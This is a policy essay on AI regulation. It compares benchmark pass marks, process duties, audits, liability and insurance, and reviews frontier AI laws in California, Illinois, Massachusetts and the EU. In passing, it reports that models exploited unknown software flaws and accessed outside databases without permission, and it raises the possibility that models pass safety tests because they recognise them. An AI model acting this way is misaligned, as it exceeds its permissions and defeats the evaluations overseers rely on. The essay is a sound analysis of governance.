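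A hypothetical rule might read: "Before release, the developer shall show that its model refuses at least 95 per cent of the 1,000 dangerous requests published in Benchmark X." A developer could meet it by training on the published requests, testing a version it doesn't sell, and repeating the test until it passes. The table gives a revised version of each part of the rule.

| Original | Replacement | Reason |
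|---|---|---|
| "Before release" | Before release and every six months while the product is on sale | Products change and attackers find new methods |
| "the developer shall show" | A tester that the regulator chooses runs the test | The developer no longer controls the questions or grading |
| "its model" | The product exactly as sold, and separately the model without safeguards | The second result determines how much security the developer needs |
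| "refuses at least 95 per cent" | Refuses at least 964 of 1,000 requests for each of five grave harms, and answers at least 95 per cent of matching harmless requests | A good result on one harm cannot hide a bad one on another, and refusing everything fails |
| "published in Benchmark X" | New secret requests from a published list of topics, which the regulator corrects each year using incident reports | Developers know what the rule covers but cannot train on the questions |
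| No limit on attempts | Two attempts, the second only on the parts the product failed, with every result reported | Luck and selective reporting matter less |

A product whose true refusal rate is 95 per cent for one of the harms would pass that part of the test within two attempts about 4 per cent of the time. A product with a true rate of 97 per cent for each of the five harms would pass every refusal test about 93 per cent of the time. A regulator may well want a stricter standard than 95 per cent for nerve agents, and checking it would take more questions.

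The new rule is much more expensive. Each round needs 5,000 dangerous requests and 5,000 harmless ones, not counting any second attempts. If writing and checking a request costs $50, a round costs $500,000. A sealed testing environment would let the tester use the same requests for every developer in a round, because none of them would see the requests. With ten developers, each developer's share would be $50,000.

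## Choosing between pass marks and other legal duties

The rewritten rule would still test only how a product answers requests. A developer could pass it while keeping its model weights on a badly protected server. Legislators can cover work such as server security by imposing a process duty, which requires a developer to run a risk-management procedure but sets no score. They can also require independent audits, make developers pay for harm, or make them buy insurance.

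| Instrument | What a developer has reason to invest in | Cost to the regulator | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | Whatever raises the score | Low for each model, plus the cost of new questions | Developers drill for the test, or the test goes out of date |
| Process duty | Planning, records, and fixes for the risks that planning uncovers | Low if officials only collect plans, high if they judge them | Plans become paperwork |
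| Independent audit | Controls that an outsider can check | Moderate, since someone has to supervise the auditors | Auditors go easy on the companies that pay them |
| Liability | Preventing harm that victims can prove and the developer can afford to pay for | Almost nothing until there is a lawsuit | The harm is too large or too hard to trace |
| Insurance | Whatever lowers the premium | Low, because insurers do the checking | Insurers have no data, or exclude the worst losses |

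### Process duties

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, explain when process duties make sense. A regulator can specify equipment or methods if firms are similar, and can specify a result if it can measure that result cheaply. If firms differ widely and the result is hard to measure, it can still require each firm to study its own risks and plan how to control them. American meat plants, for example, must identify the points where contamination could enter, set limits there and keep records of their checks.

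Catastrophic AI risk fits this description well. Developers know far more about their systems than officials do, and nobody can count the catastrophes that a safeguard prevented. The risk that a model helps someone make nerve agents fits it less well, because a tester can fairly easily measure how often the model refuses such requests.

Some of the best evidence on process duties comes from pollution regulation. In the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to review their use of toxic chemicals and write plans to reduce it, but generally did not require them to carry out the plans. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared these states with others, using records from about 31,000 factories. The planning rules cut toxic releases by roughly 30 per cent, and factories under them were more likely to change their production methods. But the effect was visible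 for only about six years after a state adopted its rule.

Managers may have found cheap savings in the first few years and then run out of them, or later plans may have been copies of earlier ones. The states needed a stronger rule in the first case and inspectors who read the plans in the second. The factories also reported their own releases, so part of the improvement could come from changes in reporting.

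A planning duty might stay useful for longer in AI, because each new model brings new risks to look for, while a factory may make the same paint for decades. But it would be harder to notice when the duty had stopped working, because there is no count for the risk of losing control of a model like the pounds of chemicals Bennear could count.

A process duty can also displace durable work. Writing a plan only to have it on file is much like drilling for a test. In the worked model, it would count as test-specific work with a tracking of zero. It also takes up the time of the few people who understand the AI model well enough to write the plan.

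Laws that hold developers to their own plans also give developers a reason to promise less. National Law Review reports that Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to follow its own published framework, and up to $3 million for later ones. A developer that promises to attack its own network every month breaks the law if it skips a month, but probably wouldn't if it had promised only to do so "regularly". The legislature could set minimum contents for each plan, although a long list would turn the duty into a checklist.

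### Independent audits

An auditor can find out whether a company does what its plan describes, but may have reasons not to report the truth. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this with several hundred factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Those auditors tended to create bunching by reporting emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher.

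For about half the factories, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report compliance, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it cannot show which mattered most.

American AI rules go only part of the way towards the Gujarat arrangement. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a California law of September 2026 bars auditors from reviewing their own earlier work or clients in which they have a financial interest. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224*, an amendment offered in July 2026, would stop developers from tying an evaluator's pay to the result. The developer would still choose the evaluator, and would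 pay for the work unless the state found another source of money, so an evaluator hoping for another contract would have a reason to be lenient. The amendment would also let the attorney general rate evaluators publicly, partly on their record of finding serious risks, which would give them a reason to be strict.

The scope of an audit matters as much as who pays for it. In Illinois, the auditor will examine a developer's compliance with the law and its internal controls, but a developer could perfectly follow a weak framework. The Massachusetts amendment also requires an evaluator to assess each catastrophic risk directly and report any disagreement with the developer's assessment. Direct assessment is more useful but requires rarer skills.

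There may be too few people with those skills. Four industry groups, in a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), described AI auditing as "virtually non-existent", without agreed procedures or rules of conduct. Technology companies benefit from delay, but supporters of audits have also allowed for the shortage. According to the committee's analysis of California's 2025 bill, an early version would have given the profession time to grow before making audits compulsory, though the final law left audits out.

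Frequent evaluations can also displace lasting investment in safety. The Massachusetts amendment would require one at least every 120 days, only about a month longer than the three-month timetable that Anthropic blamed for rushed testing. An outside evaluator would do most of the work, but the developer's own experts would have to answer its questions three times a year.

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes giving private organisations a much larger role. The government would set the required outcomes and license private regulators, and each developer would have to hire one. These regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways to reach the outcomes, and could pay engineers more than a government can.

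Licensed regulators could also compete by being lenient. The government could withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients kept causing harm, but after a catastrophe that would be too late. To catch lenient regulators earlier, it would need another measure of safety, which might well be a benchmark. California's SB 813 adopts part of the idea by giving state credentials to "independent verification organizations", but developers do not have to use these organizations.

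### Liability and insurance

A developer that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent that harm even if no test or plan mentions it. Liability also doesn't require the state to predict what could go wrong. But Shavell (1984) points out in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* that liability gives firms too little incentive to prevent harm when they could not pay for all the damage or when victims might never sue.

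Suppose an accident would cost $100 billion, and a safeguard would cut its yearly chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The safeguard is worth $50 million a year to society. If the developer has only $20 billion to lose, the safeguard is worth at most $10 million a year to the developer's owners, who would reject it at $30 million a year. When a chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice, the developer can pay the full damages, so liability makes preventing the error worth as much to the owners as to society.

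If passing a test were a complete defence in court, liability would no longer give developers a financial reason to fix problems outside the test. The requirement would then displace work that liability had encouraged, even if the test took up no staff time. California avoided this in SB 813, under which an audit is relevant to a lawsuit over harm from a model but does not settle it, according to Mondaq.

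Insurance turns a rare large loss into a regular premium, which insurers can lower for careful customers. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) studied leaks from underground fuel tanks in the United States. When one state closed its public clean-up fund and left owners to buy private insurance, costly leaks fell by more than 20 per cent. Insurers charged more for leak-prone tanks, so owners closed or replaced them.

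Those insurers could learn from many past leaks, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes. Without data, an insurer would probably base premiums on whatever evidence was cheapest to collect, perhaps benchmark scores, and developers would then have the same reason to train for the test. The insurer would probably also cap or exclude the largest losses, so insurance looks more promising for common, moderate harms than for catastrophes.

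### What frontier AI law requires

In early December 2026, none of the main American and European laws for the most capable ("frontier") models contained a numerical pass mark for safety, and neither did the leading proposals with a published text.

| Law or proposal | Main duty | Numerical pass mark | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Assess and reduce severe risks, using risk tiers defined in advance | None; developers define the tiers | The developer, then the European Commission's AI Office |
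| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | None | The developer; the attorney general enforces |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same as California's | None | The developer; the attorney general enforces |
| Illinois's Act of July 2026 | Similar, plus annual audits from 2028 | None | An auditor checks compliance; the attorney general enforces |
| Massachusetts Senate provision, not yet law | Independent evaluation of catastrophic risks | None | An outside evaluator |
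| US Senate draft, unpublished | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes | None reported | The federal government, which could block a release, and the courts |

These laws mostly use numbers to define whom or what they cover. Illinois places most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Brookings. None of these figures is a score that a model must reach.

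The European code comes closest to a pass mark. Developers of general-purpose models can use it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that do must set measurable risk tiers, explain why they consider a given level of risk acceptable, and not proceed if the risk is too high. But each developer chooses its own tiers, much as xAI chose its own limits, although the AI Office can challenge them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus in America and abroad around published safety frameworks.

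The AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois have almost the same definitions and requirements, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, but Illinois also requires a third-party audit. The framework Illinois requires from developers covers several kinds of lasting safety work that a question-and-answer test would miss, including securing unreleased model weights and addressing risks from a company's own use of its models. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the change and a reason for it within 30 days.

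The Massachusetts provision would go further, but it may not become law. Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026) explains that the state Senate passed it in July as part of an economic development bill, and that the House version has no such provision. As of early December, negotiators from the two chambers had not agreed, and they have until 5 January 2027. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic broke with other technology companies over the proposal. The July amendment closely follows Anthropic's published plan for independent evaluation. That doesn't make it a bad plan, but the duty would add less work for Anthropic, which already publishes risk reports and invites outside reviews, than for a rival that does neither.

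The US Senate's draft bill would let the government block unsafe models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by late September. President Trump has also suggested that he would not sign a bill with new rules for AI.

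The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would license private assessors and let the commerce secretary suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). In November, one of its two lead authors was rewriting it to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but in early December there was still no agreement on the core of a federal law (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

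### California's first year

SB 53 has the longest record of the American laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed it for the Carnegie Endowment a year after it passed, and describes its purpose as producing evidence to inform later laws. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the reasons for them, and public bodies check those claims.

They found that several dangers became real over that year, as models discovered and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. They conclude that the law is a critical first step but that California needs to strengthen its system of evaluators, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. These findings concern gaps in the law and don't measure whether it led developers to do more safety work.

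Americans for Responsible Innovation had already objected in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that California had no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The state began to respond in September 2026, when the governor brought forward its new register of auditors and asked experts whether verifiers should work inside the laboratories and check companies' frameworks and risk reports.

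### Whether to add pass marks to these laws

A framework law lets the developer decide how safe is safe enough, so a company can comply fully with a framework that requires very little. The fines are also small. If delaying a launch by a month would cost a developer $50 million, it will not wait just to avoid a $1 million fine, although it might to avoid bad publicity. A pass mark that blocks release would be much harder to ignore.

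Officials with the power to block models also need a standard for when to use it. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable" care under the Senate draft (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). A stated pass mark would give officials a score that is hard to dispute. Without one, a blocked company could argue in court that a rival released a similar model unchallenged, and officials might avoid using the power for fear of losing.

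Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares frontier models with aircraft. He wants outside testers to examine the models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, which the Assembly committee quotes at length, the government would block or reverse the release of a model that fell short of high safety standards.

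AI regulators have no equivalent of the decades of crash investigations that aviation regulators can draw on, and a pass mark for loss of control could certify models that passed only because they recognised the test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticises OpenAI's rival proposal, in which evaluators could not block a release, for depending on thresholds and assessors that mostly don't exist yet.

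Legislatures are also slow to correct a number they have set. The stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac went out of date in six years, and the AI evaluations of six years ago would be almost useless for assessing today's agents. A pass mark could also weaken the rest of the law. If failing a refusal test stopped a launch, while neglecting the Illinois Act's duties on security and incident response risked only a fine, managers would put the test first.

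These objections are strong against a pass mark for every catastrophic risk, but much weaker against one for refusing to help with weapons, because that test measures something close to the harm itself. A legislature could authorize an agency to set and revise such a mark. Failing should block a release, but passing should neither guarantee approval nor protect the company in court, so that the agency still has a reason to look beyond the test result.

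### Which instrument suits which problem

A pass mark is the better choice when a tester can measure the dangerous behaviour directly, the agency can afford new secret questions, and some developers would otherwise do very little. If the agency cannot renew the questions, it should set the mark low and use it only to remove the worst products.

Process duties suit risks that differ between companies or that nobody can score, such as the theft of model weights or the loss of control of an internal model. They work only if someone competent reads the plans. Bennear's results suggest that the benefit is likely to fade and that a legislature should review the duty after about five years. Where the regulator lacks the staff to read the plans, it makes sense to add an audit, provided the developer doesn't choose the auditor. If there aren't yet enough good auditors, compulsory audits by them every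 two years would probably achieve more than audits every four months by whoever is available.

Liability is best when harms are common enough to price, the developer can pay for them, and victims know what caused them. It should also back up every other instrument, because it covers harms that the drafters did not foresee. Compulsory insurance makes sense when a developer might not be able to pay and insurers have some loss data. Neither gives developers enough incentive to prevent a catastrophe whose damage would exceed any company's assets, so the state has to act before the harm occurs.

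Most developers create several of these problems at once, so one instrument will rarely be enough. For a company that sells a chatbot and also trains more powerful models for its own use, a sensible combination would be a pass mark for weapons requests, an audited security plan for the weights, and liability for bad advice to customers. The unreleased models need a process duty and an outside evaluator with access to them, because a test before release would come too late.

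Combining duties gives the same experts more work, but a legislature can reduce the load by letting one piece of work serve several purposes. SB 813 partly does this by allowing auditors to reuse assessments that companies prepared under similar rules. More importantly, neglecting an unscored duty should have consequences as serious as failing the test. If an agency can delay a launch because of a low refusal score, it should also be able to delay one because an auditor found the model weights unprotected.
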